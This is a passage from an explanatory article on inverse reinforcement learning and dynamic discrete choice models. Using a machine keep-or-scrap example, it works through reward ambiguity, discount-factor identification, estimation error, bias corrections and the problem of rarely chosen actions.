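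Some uses of a recovered reward involve no new environment. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that even using ln π as the reward ranks fixed policies (rules for choosing an action in each state) correctly. Shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so the differences in value between policies are the same under every reward that fits. With ln π as the reward, for example, keeping a new machine for ever is worth −4.22 and scrapping it at once is worth −3.91, again a difference of 0.30. The result requires the transitions and the discount factor to be the same as when the choices were recorded.

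How much the ambiguity matters therefore depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that if the aim is only to imitate someone, the inferred preferences need not match the person's real ones. The match matters if the aim is to learn what the person wants, or if a machine will pursue the recovered reward in an environment that works differently from the one where the data were collected.

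### Evidence from a second environment

Asset prices are one way to choose between rewards that fit equally well. Another is to observe choices made with the same preferences under different transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate credit Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch (2021) with showing that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity. A wrong set of rewards fits the choices in every environment only if its difference from the true set is a shaping term in all of them, and shaping terms depend on the transition probabilities.

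Suppose the owner of a second workshop has the same rewards as the first owner, and every new machine she keeps becomes old. If she scraps 7.3% of her new machines, scrapping a new machine must be worth the same as scrapping an old one. If she scraps 16.2%, scrapping a new machine must be worth 2 more than scrapping an old one.

The rewards are still not fully determined, because adding 1 to the value of scrapping any machine and 0.1 to the yearly reward for keeping one leaves the choices in both workshops unchanged. This won't affect predictions about how fast machines age, but it would affect a prediction about machines that might be destroyed in a fire, because a fire ends the yearly rewards without paying the scrap value.

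The method assumes that the two owners have the same rewards and understand how their own machines age. If the second owner dislikes new machines, the observer will mistake her taste for information about scrap values.

Machine-learning researchers have also tried restricting the reward instead of fixing an anchor. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, can assume that the reward depends only on the state and learn the reward and the shaping function together. Kang shows that this separates the two only under demanding conditions. The same action in the same state must always lead to the same next state, which is not true of machines that age at random. The states must also be sufficiently connected, and training must reach its exact optimum.

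### How much does the chooser care about the future?

All of these calculations took the discount factor as given. If the owner ignored the future, her choices would imply that keeping an old machine earns her 0.41 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, they imply that it loses her 0.42. So the sign of the reward inferred from the same choices depends on the discount factor, which researchers often just set to a plausible value such as 0.95.

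To estimate the discount factor, researchers look for something that changes a person's future without changing her current reward. Abbring and Daljord give an example from American drug insurance. Under one schedule, patients paid 25% of the cost of their drugs until their spending for the year reached $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. A patient who ignored the future would cut back only after reaching the threshold, but one who looked ahead would start to cut back as she approached it, while she was still paying 25%.

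The same idea works for the machine. Suppose that some new machines come from a faulty batch. They earn as much as other new machines this year, but if the owner keeps them they are certain to be old next year. Scrapping any machine is worth 0. The owner scraps 7.3% of the faulty machines and 2% of the others, so the log-odds of keeping are 2.54 and 3.89, a difference of 1.35. The expected value of next year's machine differs by ½ × (3.91 − 0.92) = 1.50. Current rewards are equal, so the whole difference in log-odds must come from the discounted future:

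β = 1.35 / 1.50 = 0.90

Unlike the unrestricted model, this one can fail a test. If the owner scrapped 16.2% of the faulty machines, the same calculation would give a discount factor of 1.50. That would mean she cared more about next year than about this one, so the observer would have good reason to think that an assumption was wrong. The wrong assumption could be the anchor, since the owner would scrap exactly 16.2% if scrapping any new machine were worth 2.

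Abbring and Daljord show that a single comparison yields only one discount factor when an action ends the problem, as scrapping does, or resets the state, as replacing a bus engine does. In other problems, the size of the future difference depends on the discount factor, so several values may fit. In one example with three states and two actions, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both explain the choices perfectly, because the person might care little about a large difference in future prospects or a lot about a small one. Abbring and Daljord also prove that, apart from values very close to 1, only a finite number of discount factors can fit, as long as the comparison is informative. A second comparison may then rule out the wrong ones.

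This still assumes that people discount each additional year by the same factor. Many people instead seem to be present-biased, giving extra weight to the present over all later periods. Their behaviour depends on two discount factors, and *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that recovering both requires at least two such comparisons.

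## How much does a small error in the probabilities change the answer?

So far we have treated the choice probabilities as exact, but researchers estimate them from a limited number of decisions. If 1,000 owners of new machines each have a 2% chance of scrapping theirs, the expected number who do is 20, but the actual number will usually be between 11 and 29. This error would hardly affect a forecast of next year's scrap metal, but it matters more for inferring values, because taking logarithms magnifies errors in small probabilities and the estimated value of one state affects the inferred rewards in others.

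### The sensitivity of the log-odds

The log-odds of an action with probability p are ln p − ln(1 − p). Their slope shows how much the inferred value difference changes when p changes slightly:

1/p + 1/(1−p) = 1 / (p(1−p))

At p = 0.5 the slope is 4, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point changes the value difference by 0.004. At p = 0.99 the slope is 101, and the same error changes it by about 0.1.

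Sampling error in the frequency itself is smaller near the extremes, which partly compensates. With n independent decisions, the standard error of the frequency (the typical size of its sampling error) is √(p(1−p)/n). Multiplying this by the slope gives the standard error of the log-odds:

1 / √(n p(1−p))

With 1,000 decisions, the numbers are as follows.

| Probability | Log-odds | Standard error of the frequency | Sensitivity | Standard error of the log-odds |
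|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.016 | 4 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.009 | 11 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.003 | 101 | 0.32 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.001 | 1,001 | 1.0 |

When one action is rare, n p(1−p) is roughly the number of times people took that action. Ten recorded scrappings therefore give a standard error of about 0.32, whether they come from 1,000 machines or 100,000. Stronger preferences take more decisions to measure with the same precision. A standard error of 0.1 requires 400 decisions if the split is 50–50, but about 100,000 if people choose one action 99.9% of the time.

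### A bias from the curve

Sampling errors in the log-odds also don't average out. Suppose the true scrapping rate is 2%, and half of all samples show 1% while the other half show 3%. The frequencies are right on average, but the log-odds of keeping are 4.60 in the first half and 3.48 in the second, which average 4.04 instead of the true 3.89. The log-odds curve gets steeper as scrapping gets rarer, so underestimating the scrapping rate shifts the log-odds more than overestimating it by the same amount.

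For reasonably large samples, this bias is approximately (p − ½) times the square of the standard error. With 1,000 new machines, the bias is 0.02 and the standard error is 0.23, so the bias hardly matters for a single state. But researchers often fit a few parameters to many states at once. Across 100 such states, the random errors partly cancel and the standard error of the average falls to 0.02, but the bias is still 0.02.

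Leaving out states where nobody took the rare action causes a bias in the opposite direction. Researchers often omit these states because their estimated log-odds are infinite, but the remaining states make the action look more common than it is. If the true scrapping rate is 1% and each state has 100 observations, the average log-odds against scrapping across the remaining states is 4.24 instead of 4.60.

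*A Simulation Estimator for Dynamic Models of Discrete Choice* (Hotz, Miller and colleagues, 1994) measured the combined effect on simulated data. It used Rust's model of bus engines with 90 mileage categories, a discount factor of 0.9 and a true replacement cost of 8. The monthly probability of replacement ranged from about 0.03% for the lowest mileage to 14% for the highest. The paper's estimator calculates the log-odds in each category and simulates future behaviour from the estimated probabilities. The table shows the average estimate of the replacement cost over 100 samples.

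| Method | 10,000 bus-months | 50,000 bus-months |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, solving the full problem | 8.041 | 8.025 |
| Log-odds from raw frequencies | 6.513 | 7.582 |
| Log-odds from true probabilities | 7.966 | 7.990 |
| Log-odds with a standard small-sample correction | 6.300 | 7.263 |
| Log-odds after averaging over similar mileages | 7.498 | 7.879 |

With raw frequencies and the smaller sample, the estimate is 19% too low. The shortfall of 1.49 is more than twice the standard error of 0.56 that Hotz and colleagues calculated from one of the samples, so sampling error alone would rarely produce it. Using the true probabilities for the log-odds removes nearly all of the bias, even though the simulated futures still use estimated ones, so the bias came mostly from the log-odds.

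The standard correction, which adds a small amount to both parts of the odds, made things worse. Averaging over similar mileages helped here, but not in a second experiment with a replacement cost of 2, where few buses reached a high mileage. In that experiment, averaging lowered the estimated cost of mileage from 0.071 to 0.046, further from the true value of 0.09. It's hard to know in advance which remedy will help, because that depends on where the data are sparse.

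### Following an error through the dynamic problem

In the keep-or-scrap example with new and old machines, let p be the scrapping rate for new machines and q the rate for old ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for keeping a new machine is

r(new) = ln((1−p)/p) + 0.45 ln p + 0.45 ln q

The first term is the value of keeping, and the other two subtract the discounted future value. The next table shows the effect of errors in the recorded rates. Its last column gives the value of keeping a new machine forever, ignoring shocks, when scrapping it at once is worth 0.

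| Recorded scrapping, new and old | Reward for keeping new | Reward for keeping old | Keeping a new machine for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 40% (correct) | 1.72 | −0.42 | −0.30 |
| 1% and 40% | 2.11 | −0.42 | 0.41 |
| 2% and 30% | 1.59 | −0.24 | 0.96 |
| 1% and 20% | 1.80 | −0.06 | 2.76 |

Recording a scrapping rate of 1% instead of 2% for new machines raises the log-odds of keeping one by 0.70. It also makes next year's machine look more valuable, which offsets 0.31 of that increase, so the recovered reward rises by 0.39. An error of this size is plausible. If the true rate is 2%, owners will scrap exactly one machine in a sample of 100 about 27% of the time.

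Recording 30% instead of 40% for old machines lowers the recovered reward for keeping a new machine to 1.59, even though the recorded choices about new machines are the same. Old machines now look more valuable, so the prospect of owning one explains more of the owner's willingness to keep a new machine, and this year's payoff explains less.

In the last row, both recorded rates are half the true ones. This error is larger than the one in the second row, yet it changes the reward for keeping a new machine by only 0.08. The reward is Q minus the discounted average of V, so if Q and V are too high by the same amount C in every state, most of the error cancels and the reward is too high by (1 − β)C, which is a tenth of C here. Less of the error cancels for old machines. Halving their scrapping rate raises V by 0.69 but raises the log-odds of keeping by 0.98, because the probability of keeping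 also rises, from 60% to 80%.

Errors grow again when someone uses the recovered rewards to calculate values. If each year's reward is wrong by at most ε, the discounted total is wrong by at most

ε(1 + β + β² + …) = ε / (1 − β)

This factor is 10 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. It is a worst case, in which the error has the same size and sign every year. An old machine meets that condition because it stays old. In the third row, the reward for keeping one is wrong by 0.18, and the value of keeping it for ever is wrong by 1.83. All three sets of wrong frequencies also change the recommendation for new machines. They make keeping one for ever look better than scrapping it at once, though it is slightly worse.

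The same factor makes it hard to check a numerical solution. Rawat and Rust show that if a constant C is added to the correct value of every state, the equation linking this year's values to next year's fails by only (1 − β)C. With a discount factor of 0.99, values that are wrong by 100 therefore produce an error of only 1 in the equation. If every action leads to further choices, adding a constant to all the values doesn't change behaviour. In a related example from Kang, forgetting to centre the shocks on zero raises every Q by 0.577 × β/(1 − β), which is 5.2 for a discount factor of 0.9, but leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Adding a constant to future values does change behaviour when an action such as scrapping ends the problem at a fixed value, because it raises the value of keeping but not of scrapping.

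### Why small mistakes about future behaviour can be harmless

Using −ln π(scrap|s) for V kept the example simple but made the result fragile, because any error in the scrapping rate directly changes V. Another way to calculate the future value is less sensitive to these errors.

Suppose a researcher wants to test a candidate reward r for keeping an old machine. If the owner keeps it with probability k each year, her position is worth

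W(k) = [k r + H(k)] / (1 − 0.9k)

Here H(k) = −k ln k − (1−k) ln(1−k) is the average shock she gains by choosing when to keep and when to scrap. The denominator accounts for the years that follow if she keeps. With the true reward of −0.42, W is 0.9163 at her actual probability of 60%, 0.9158 at 61%, and 0.858 at 70%. A one-point error lowers W by 0.0005, and a ten-point error lowers it by over a hundred times as much.

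The reason is that the owner has already chosen the best probability. If moving it slightly in one direction increased W, she would have moved it. Because W is smooth, its slope is zero at that probability, so a small error changes W in proportion to the square of the error. *Euler Equations for the Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models* (Aguirregabiria and Magesan, 2013) shows that any choice between separate options in this kind of model is equivalent to choosing the probabilities directly, so the usual calculus of maximisation applies.

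Suppose owners scrap 40% of old machines in the records, but a smoothed first-stage estimate gives a different figure. The researcher uses the first-stage figure only to represent owners' future behaviour, then finds the reward that makes the model predict the recorded 40%.

| First-stage scrapping rate | Reward, using −ln π(scrap) for the future | Reward, using W for the future |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.419 | −0.419 |
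| 39% | −0.442 | −0.419 |
| 30% | −0.678 | −0.400 |

The ten-point error changes the reward by 0.26 with the terminating-action formula and by 0.02 with W. Aguirregabiria and Magesan note that calculating the full stream of future payoffs makes the best use of the data in large samples, while shortcuts such as the terminating action lose some precision.

The remaining error of 0.02 is easy to remove. At the estimated reward of −0.400, the model predicts that owners scrap 40% of old machines. Replacing the first-stage 30% with this prediction and estimating again gives −0.419. Removing the error takes more rounds in larger models, where a few parameters govern many states.

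This iterated estimator, usually called nested pseudo-likelihood, comes from Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002), *Swapping the Nested Fixed Point Algorithm*. They show that in large samples, the estimates from every round, starting with the Hotz–Miller one, have the same distribution as maximum likelihood estimates. Iterating therefore helps in small samples, where they found a trade-off between precision and computing time.

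Iteration can't correct a sampling error in the choice frequencies when the model has a separate reward for each state. If a small sample happens to show owners scrapping 30% of old machines, every such method gives −0.24, including maximum likelihood. Iteration helps when the model links the states, because data on well-observed states then help estimate the others. If the model is wrong, though, iteration can make the answer worse, because it replaces the observed frequencies with the model's predictions.

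The flat top protects against errors in choice probabilities, but not in transition probabilities, since the owner doesn't choose how fast her machine ages. If 60% of new machines in the records become old within a year, when the true probability is 50%, the inferred reward for keeping a new one rises from 1.72 to 1.99. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019) point out in *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the protection against first-stage errors does not carry over to problems with continuous states, such as exact mileage or income.

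Adusumilli and Eckardt's own method avoids modelling the transitions. They approximate the future terms by a weighted sum of simple functions of the state and action, and find the weights by solving one small set of linear equations built from recorded steps. They compare this to ordinary regression, with a value function in place of the outcome. A revised version, *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Adusumilli and Eckardt, 2025), adds an alternative that builds the approximation through a sequence of flexible regressions. Both methods are fast and can handle many state variables. Sampling error in the recorded steps remains even without an explicit transition model, so the 2019 version adds a correction for continuous states.

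### Locally robust corrections

The correction is most useful when the first stage uses machine learning. Methods such as random forests and the lasso (a regression that shrinks coefficients and sets many of them to zero) allow some bias to reduce noise, and their errors tend to shrink more slowly than those of a simple average. If they shrink with the fourth root of the sample size, then with 10,000 observations they are around 1/10, while ordinary sampling error is around 1/100. A first-stage error that enters the answer directly would then be about ten times the sampling error, but if only its square enters, it adds around 1/100, about the same as the sampling error.

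*Supplement to "Locally Robust Semiparametric Estimation"* (Chernozhukov, Escanciano and colleagues, 2022) shows that simply plugging a lasso first stage into a second stage does not generally give errors that shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Standard confidence intervals can then be badly wrong.

The main paper, *Locally Robust Semiparametric Estimation* (Chernozhukov, Escanciano and colleagues, 2022), offers a general remedy. It adds a term equal to the difference between what people did and what the first stage predicted, multiplied by a weight that measures how strongly the final answer depends on that prediction.

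Suppose again that a smoothed first stage gives a scrapping rate of 30% for old machines, while the rate in the records is 40%. The uncorrected reward for keeping a new machine is then 1.59. Its slope with respect to the old machines' scrapping rate is 0.45/0.30 = 1.5, and the recorded rate is 10 percentage points higher than the predicted rate, so the correction is 1.5 × 0.10 = 0.15. This raises the reward to 1.74. The true reward is 1.72, so the correction reduces the error from 0.13 to 0.02.

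This works because the correction follows the slope of the curve, which is accurate for small errors. It works less well for the other mistake, where the first stage gives 1% for new machines when the records show 2%. The slope at 1% is −56, so the correction lowers the reward from 2.11 to 1.55. This overshoots, leaving a smaller error with the opposite sign, because an error of one percentage point is large relative to a probability of 2%.

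The weight has to be estimated too. In Chernozhukov and colleagues' simplest example, the error left after the correction is the average *product* of the error in the prediction and the error in the weight. If each error is around a tenth, the product is around a hundredth, and if either is zero, no error is left.

A flexible first stage partly memorises its training data, so its predictions look too good on those records and the correction comes out too small. Cross-fitting avoids this by dividing the data into groups and predicting each group's choices with a model trained on the other groups. Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend five groups for a few thousand observations and ten for smaller samples.

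An earlier version, *Locally Robust Semiparametric Estimation* (Chernozhukov, Escanciano and colleagues, 2016), tested the correction on a simulated problem loosely based on bus engines. The owner replaced the engine in about one period out of eight. The experiment used 10,000 samples, each containing 1,000 decisions by one owner. The true parameters were −3 for the cost of wear and −4 for the cost of replacement. A valid 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of samples. The table shows the size of the average bias and how often the intervals contained the true value, first without the correction and then with it.

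| First-stage method | Bias in cost of wear | Intervals containing the truth | Bias in replacement cost | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local averaging (kernel) | 0.24 → 0.05 | 1% → 95% | 0.08 → 0.02 | 86% → 92% |
| Quadratic regression | 0.00 → 0.00 | 91% → 95% | 0.14 → 0.01 | 89% → 92% |
| Logit lasso | 0.12 → 0.09 | 74% → 93% | 0.25 → 0.01 | 84% → 95% |
| Random forest | 0.15 → 0.00 | 91% → 100% | 0.44 → 0.00 | 98% → 98% |
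| Boosted trees | 0.10 → 0.03 | 99% → 99% | 0.28 → 0.09 | 99% → 97% |

In the first row, the bias of 0.24 is only 8% of the true cost of wear, but the estimates varied so little between samples that the uncorrected intervals almost always missed the true value. The correction fixed this. With quadratic regression, however, the estimates of the cost of wear were already unbiased, and the correction increased their standard deviation from 0.049 to 0.085. Random forests and boosted trees gave noisier results overall, and some of their intervals were wider than necessary.

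### Efficient estimates without a formula for the reward

Chernozhukov and colleagues still describe the reward with a few parameters, a restriction that van der Laan and colleagues drop in their work on efficient inference. They use the fact that ln π can stand in for the unknown reward when comparing policies, and derive a correction for the resulting values. Their estimates are efficient, meaning that in large samples no other well-behaved method can be more precise without adding assumptions.

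For a fixed policy, the estimator has three parts. It starts with the value calculated from the first-stage estimates. It then adds a correction for errors in the estimated future values, based on whether each recorded step led to a better or worse state than expected. The last part corrects the choice probabilities that went into ln π. For a state that the policy visits, it averages

π_new(a|s) / π̂(a|s) − 1

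over the recorded actions, where π_new is the policy under evaluation and π̂ is the first-stage estimate. If the first stage is right, this average is zero.

With ln π as the reward, the true value of keeping an old machine for ever is ln 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = −5.11. If the first stage estimates the probability of keeping at 70% instead of 60%, the uncorrected value is ln 0.7 / 0.1 = −3.57. To correct it, each recorded keep adds 1/0.7 − 1 = 0.43 to an average, and each recorded scrapping adds −1. With 60% keeps and 40% scrappings, the average is −0.14. The policy stays in this state for ever, so the correction is ten times as large, or −1.43. The corrected value is −5.00, which reduces the error from 1.54 to 0.11.

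Van der Laan and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated choosers with four actions and two continuous state variables, using 300 samples of each size. They estimated the value of a fixed policy and the value that choosers would achieve if they adapted their behaviour to new conditions.

| Quantity | Recorded sequences | Bias without correction | Bias with correction | Corrected intervals containing the truth |
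|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 2,500 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 94% |
| Fixed policy | 5,000 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 91% |
| Fixed policy | 10,000 | 0.082 | 0.014 | 97% |
| Changed behaviour | 2,500 | 0.115 | −0.028 | 90% |
| Changed behaviour | 5,000 | 0.083 | −0.013 | 91% |
| Changed behaviour | 10,000 | 0.064 | −0.009 | 94% |

For the fixed policy, the bias in the uncorrected estimate grew as the sample got larger, while the random variation fell by more than half. More data therefore made the uncorrected estimate look more trustworthy than it was. The correction barely reduced the total error with 2,500 sequences but nearly halved it with 10,000.

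They also reconstructed records for 2,104 married couples from the survey that Hotz and Miller used, and asked what would happen if sterilisation were not available. With a discount factor of 0.95, the expected discounted number of births per couple changes by −0.004 (95% interval −0.019 to 0.011). Couples who would have chosen sterilisation mostly switch to temporary contraception.

The estimated change in value is harder to interpret because it is positive, at 0.385 with an interval from 0.331 to 0.440, as if couples gained from losing an option. The calculation counts only the rewards, not the shocks. If couples chose sterilisation because of circumstances that the researchers couldn't see, the total omits the benefit of responding to those circumstances. Once that benefit is included, removing an option can never make a couple in this model better off. The interval is narrow because sampling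 error is small, but the quantity may still be a poor measure of welfare.

To prove their guarantees for these estimators, Van der Laan and colleagues also assume that every action has a probability safely above zero in every state, and that the errors in ln π shrink faster than one over the fourth root of the sample size. The correction removes only the first-order effect of those errors, so large errors in the first stage can still make the result inaccurate. Rare actions also make the correction noisy. Suppose owners scrap only 2% of new machines, and we want to evaluate a policy of scrapping all of them. Each recorded scrapping gets a weight of 1/0.02 = 50, and in a sample of 100 new machines the answer depends on about two records.

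The correction compares predicted choices with actual ones, so it can detect that the first stage estimated the scrapping rate at 1% when it was really 2%. But this comparison doesn't test whether the softmax is the right way to turn that rate into a value. If the shocks don't follow the Gumbel distribution, the estimates can converge to the wrong number, and the confidence intervals around it will keep narrowing as the sample grows.

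## What can be inferred about actions that are rarely or never chosen?

Suppose a researcher has records of 50 decisions about new machines, and none of the owners scrapped theirs. The estimated scrapping rate is 0. Since the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, the estimated value of scrapping is infinitely far below the value of keeping. This estimate is implausible, but the sample isn't unusual. If the true rate is 2%, about 36% of samples of this size contain no scrappings.

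Fitting the logit model by maximum likelihood doesn't help, because a larger gap always fits 50 choices to keep slightly better. The same thing happens in preference training when every judge picks the same answer. Hotz and Miller warned of "empty or sparse cells", where a cell is one combination of circumstances, and noted that a finite sample may always miss some cells.

### Adding a small number to the counts

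A common repair is to add a small number to both counts before taking the logarithm.

| Added to each count | Estimated scrapping rate | Value of keeping minus value of scrapping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 8.5 |

The records are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the added number.

Without any repair, the records still put a lower limit on the gap. If the true scrapping rate were 5.8%, the chance of seeing 50 keeps in a row would be only 5%. The researcher can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 5.8%, and so that the gap is at least ln(0.942/0.058) = 2.8. There is no upper limit, because a rate of one in a million fits the records even better than 2% does. With 500 decisions and no scrappings, the lower limit rises to 5.1, but there is still no upper limit.

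A one-sided limit is enough for some predictions. If the government offers a bounty of 1 for scrapping a machine this year, at most 14% of owners of new machines will accept. But if the bounty is 10, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 99.9%.

The right number to add to a count before taking its logarithm depends on the probability that the researcher is trying to estimate. Gandhi, Lu and Shi (2023), in *Estimating demand for differentiated products with zeroes in market share data*, calculated which number makes the estimated logarithm correct on average. It is about 0.5 when the expected count is large, 0.08 when the expected count is 0.1, and 0.01 when the expected count is 0.01.

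The GenPQR experiments limited predicted probabilities to between 1% and 99%. This had a similar effect, because no recovered value gap could exceed 4.6, whatever the simulated choosers did.

### Borrowing from other states

Most other remedies use information from states where the action is more common. Kernel smoothing averages the frequencies in similar states, which assumes that people in those states behave similarly. Even a small departure from that assumption matters when the action is rare. If the average gives 10% weight to old machines, which owners scrap 40% of the time, the estimated scrapping rate for new machines rises from 2% to 5.8% and the gap falls from 3.9 to 2.8. Hotz and Miller show that this averaging biases the final estimates, and they remove the bias by combining several such estimates.

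A parametric first stage fits a curve to the choice probabilities and extends it to states with little data. Suppose owners scrap 18% of four-year-old machines and 40% of six-year-old ones. If the log-odds of scrapping rise linearly with age, the scrapping rate for a new machine is 2.3%. If they rise linearly with the square root of age, it is 0.16%. Both curves match the two observed rates exactly, and 50 new machines all being kept would be unsurprising under either. But the implied gap in value between keeping and scrapping a new machine is 3.7 under the first curve and 6.5 under the second.

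Trimming leaves out states with few observations. In the bus-engine simulation with a replacement cost of 2, Hotz and colleagues dropped the mileage categories above the 20th. This removed only 58 of 10,000 observations and raised the average estimate of the mileage cost from 0.071 to 0.080, closer to the true 0.09. Adding a constant to the counts instead gave 0.019. Trimming worked partly because it selected buses by their mileage, not the owner's choices. It also relied on the model's assumption that costs rise by the same amount with each mileage category, which let the researchers infer costs in the dropped categories from the remaining data.

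Hotz and colleagues tentatively recommend smoothing when the data cover all states fairly evenly but the action is rare, and trimming when the data cluster in states where both actions are reasonably common.

A Bayesian prior makes the added information explicit. Adding 1 to each count gives the average scrapping rate under a prior in which all rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely. The same prior implies a 95% probability that the value gap is between 2.6 and 7.6. The upper end depends heavily on the prior probability of very low rates. Under the prior that corresponds to adding 0.01, the gap is more likely than not to exceed 70.

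### Products with no sales

Economists who estimate demand from sales records face this problem on a large scale. They treat a product's market share as a choice probability and use its logarithm to calculate the product's average value to shoppers. Gandhi and colleagues examined records from 93 Chicago-area supermarkets. Across 15 product categories, the share of products that sold nothing in a given store and week ranged from 24% for frozen juice to 59% for toothbrushes. Larger markets don't necessarily solve the problem, because they attract more niche products that each sell only a few units. A product with expected sales of one unit a week sells nothing in about 37% of weeks, however many people visit the store.

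Researchers often drop observations with zero sales, which makes shoppers look less sensitive to price than they are. An expensive brand of tuna may sell only in weeks when something the researcher can't see, such as a prominent display, makes it more attractive. In the remaining data, high prices tend to go with these hidden advantages, so they seem to put off fewer buyers than they really do.

Gandhi and colleagues measured the bias in simulated data, with 100 markets, 50 products and 10,000 consumers in each market. The true effect of a product characteristic on the product's average value was 1. The table shows the average estimates from three methods.

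| Products with no sales | Zeros dropped | 1 added to every count | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 19% | 0.40 | 0.53 | 1.01 |
| 41% | −0.29 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 52% | −0.09 | −0.13 | 1.02 |

With 41% zeros, dropping them gives an estimate with the wrong sign.

The last column shows their method, which replaces each uncertain logarithm with two numbers, one too high on average and one too low. They add 2 to the sales count before taking the logarithm to get the first, and add a tiny number instead to get the second. For a product that sold 1,000 units, the two logarithms differ by only 0.002, so it gives precise information. For an unsold product they differ by more than 36, so it has little influence on the estimate. The method requires assuming a minimum level of expected sales. A supermarket probably wouldn't stock a yogurt that it expected to sell less than once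 in 100 weeks, for example, so 0.01 a week is a reasonable minimum. The bounds can be wrong if the assumed minimum is too high, but a low guess is safe.

They then applied the method to canned tuna. Dropping the zeros removed about a tenth of the observations and gave an average price elasticity of −0.57, meaning that a 1% price rise reduces sales by 0.57%. The bounds gave an average elasticity of −1.51. The share of products with an elasticity weaker than −1, for which a price rise would increase revenue, was 90% with the zeros dropped and 28% with the bounds. The estimate that ignored the zeros also looked far more precise, with a standard error of 0.005 for the price coefficient, compared with 0.319 for the bounds.

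The true elasticity for tuna is unknown, and a simulation modelled on the tuna data gives some reason for caution. When 18% of observations were zeros, dropping them hardly changed the estimated price sensitivity of the median shopper, but it made shoppers look much more varied than they were, with an estimated spread of 0.82 instead of 0.5. The simulation was easier than the real problem because it treated the general appeal of each product as known.

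Even when the method works, it recovers only what products have in common (such as the effect of price) and the separate appeal of popular products. Gandhi and colleagues state that the data can't determine the separate appeal of a product that rarely sells.

### The value of a state and the value of an action

An observer may estimate the value of a state well while knowing very little about the value of a rare action. Suppose the observer knows that keeping a new machine is worth 3.89 but doesn't know what scrapping it is worth. If p is the scrapping rate, the value of the state is V = 3.89 − ln(1 − p). After 50 keeps and no scrapping, p is between 0 and 5.8%, so V is between 3.89 and 3.95. The value of scrapping is V + ln p, which could be anything below 1.1.

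The rare action has little effect on the state's value because the owner seldom takes it. Hotz and Miller's formula for the value of a state multiplies each action's −ln p by its probability p. At a probability of 2%, −ln p is 3.91 but the product is only 0.08. At 0.02%, −ln p rises to 8.52 and the product falls to 0.002. As p approaches zero, −ln p grows without limit, but the product still approaches zero. The observer can therefore say that a one-year ban on scrapping would lower the value for the owner of a new machine by at most 0.06, without knowing how bad scrapping is.

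### When the rare action is the anchor

This protection disappears if the observer measures every other value relative to the rare action. If scrapping is the anchor, with a known value of 0, the value of a new machine is −ln p, where p is the estimated probability of scrapping it. Adding 1, 0.5 or 0.01 to the counts gives values of 3.95, 4.62 and 8.52. The estimated rewards for keeping a new machine are then 1.74, 2.12 and 4.27, compared with the true 1.72.

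The error spreads further when the anchor action leads to other states. Kang shows that if the anchor's reward is zero,

V(s) = β E[V(s′)] − ln π(anchor|s)

where E[V(s′)] is the average value of the states that follow the anchor action. In Rust's bus model, the anchor is replacing the engine. Suppose a bus with a replaced engine starts the next month in the lowest mileage category. For a bus already in that category, the equation gives V = −ln π(replace) / (1 − β).

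Suppose the researcher estimates the replacement rate in the lowest mileage category at half its true value. With a discount factor of 0.9, the estimated value of that state is too high by 0.69/0.1 = 6.9. Replacing the engine returns any bus to that state, so the estimated values of all the other states are too high by 0.9 × 6.9 = 6.2. The estimated reward for running a bus another month is then too high by about 0.62, even at mileages where the researcher recorded every choice probability correctly.

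Owners have little reason to replace an engine with hardly any mileage, so the probability that they will do so, which is the one that matters most, is also one of the hardest to estimate. In the bus simulation with the high replacement cost, it was about 0.03% a month. If 10,000 bus-months were spread evenly over the 90 mileage categories, we would expect 0.03 replacements in the lowest category.

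A researcher can avoid this by choosing a common action as the anchor, if its reward is known. Another option, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* develops, is to fix a weighted average of the rewards across actions. If the weights match the observed choice frequencies, a rare action again contributes only p times −ln p to the value of the state, but if all actions have equal weight, it contributes a fixed share of −ln p, however rarely people choose it. The weights also affect van der Laan and colleagues' correction for first-stage errors. In the simplest case, where the future doesn't matter, the correction divides each action's weight by its choice probability. The result is 50 for an anchor that people choose 2% of the time, but 1 for every action when the weights match the observed frequencies.

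Estimating the average reward still requires a source of data. Medical records, for example, might show how well patients with a given condition do on average under current treatment, even if they don't link each outcome to a treatment. In an experiment with 20 actions, adding outcome data of this kind gave more accurate reward estimates than anchor methods that used only the choices.

### Why the worst actions leave the least evidence

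Much of the theory assumes that every action has some chance of being chosen. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) makes this assumption so that the data will cover the relevant decisions, and Kang notes that the softmax guarantees it whenever values are bounded. But a positive probability can be too small for the action to appear in any real dataset. The next table shows the average number of decisions needed to see the worse of two actions once.

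| Value gap | Decisions per occurrence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 150 |
| 10 | 22,000 |
| 15 | 3.3 million |
| 20 | 490 million |

Suppose that in 10,000 recorded decisions about new machines, no owner ran one without its safety guard and none set fire to the workshop. In the logit model, each of these actions is at least 8.1 worse than keeping the machine and using it normally. A fire would do far more damage, but owners avoid both actions so reliably that their choices contain almost no information about which is worse, or by how much.

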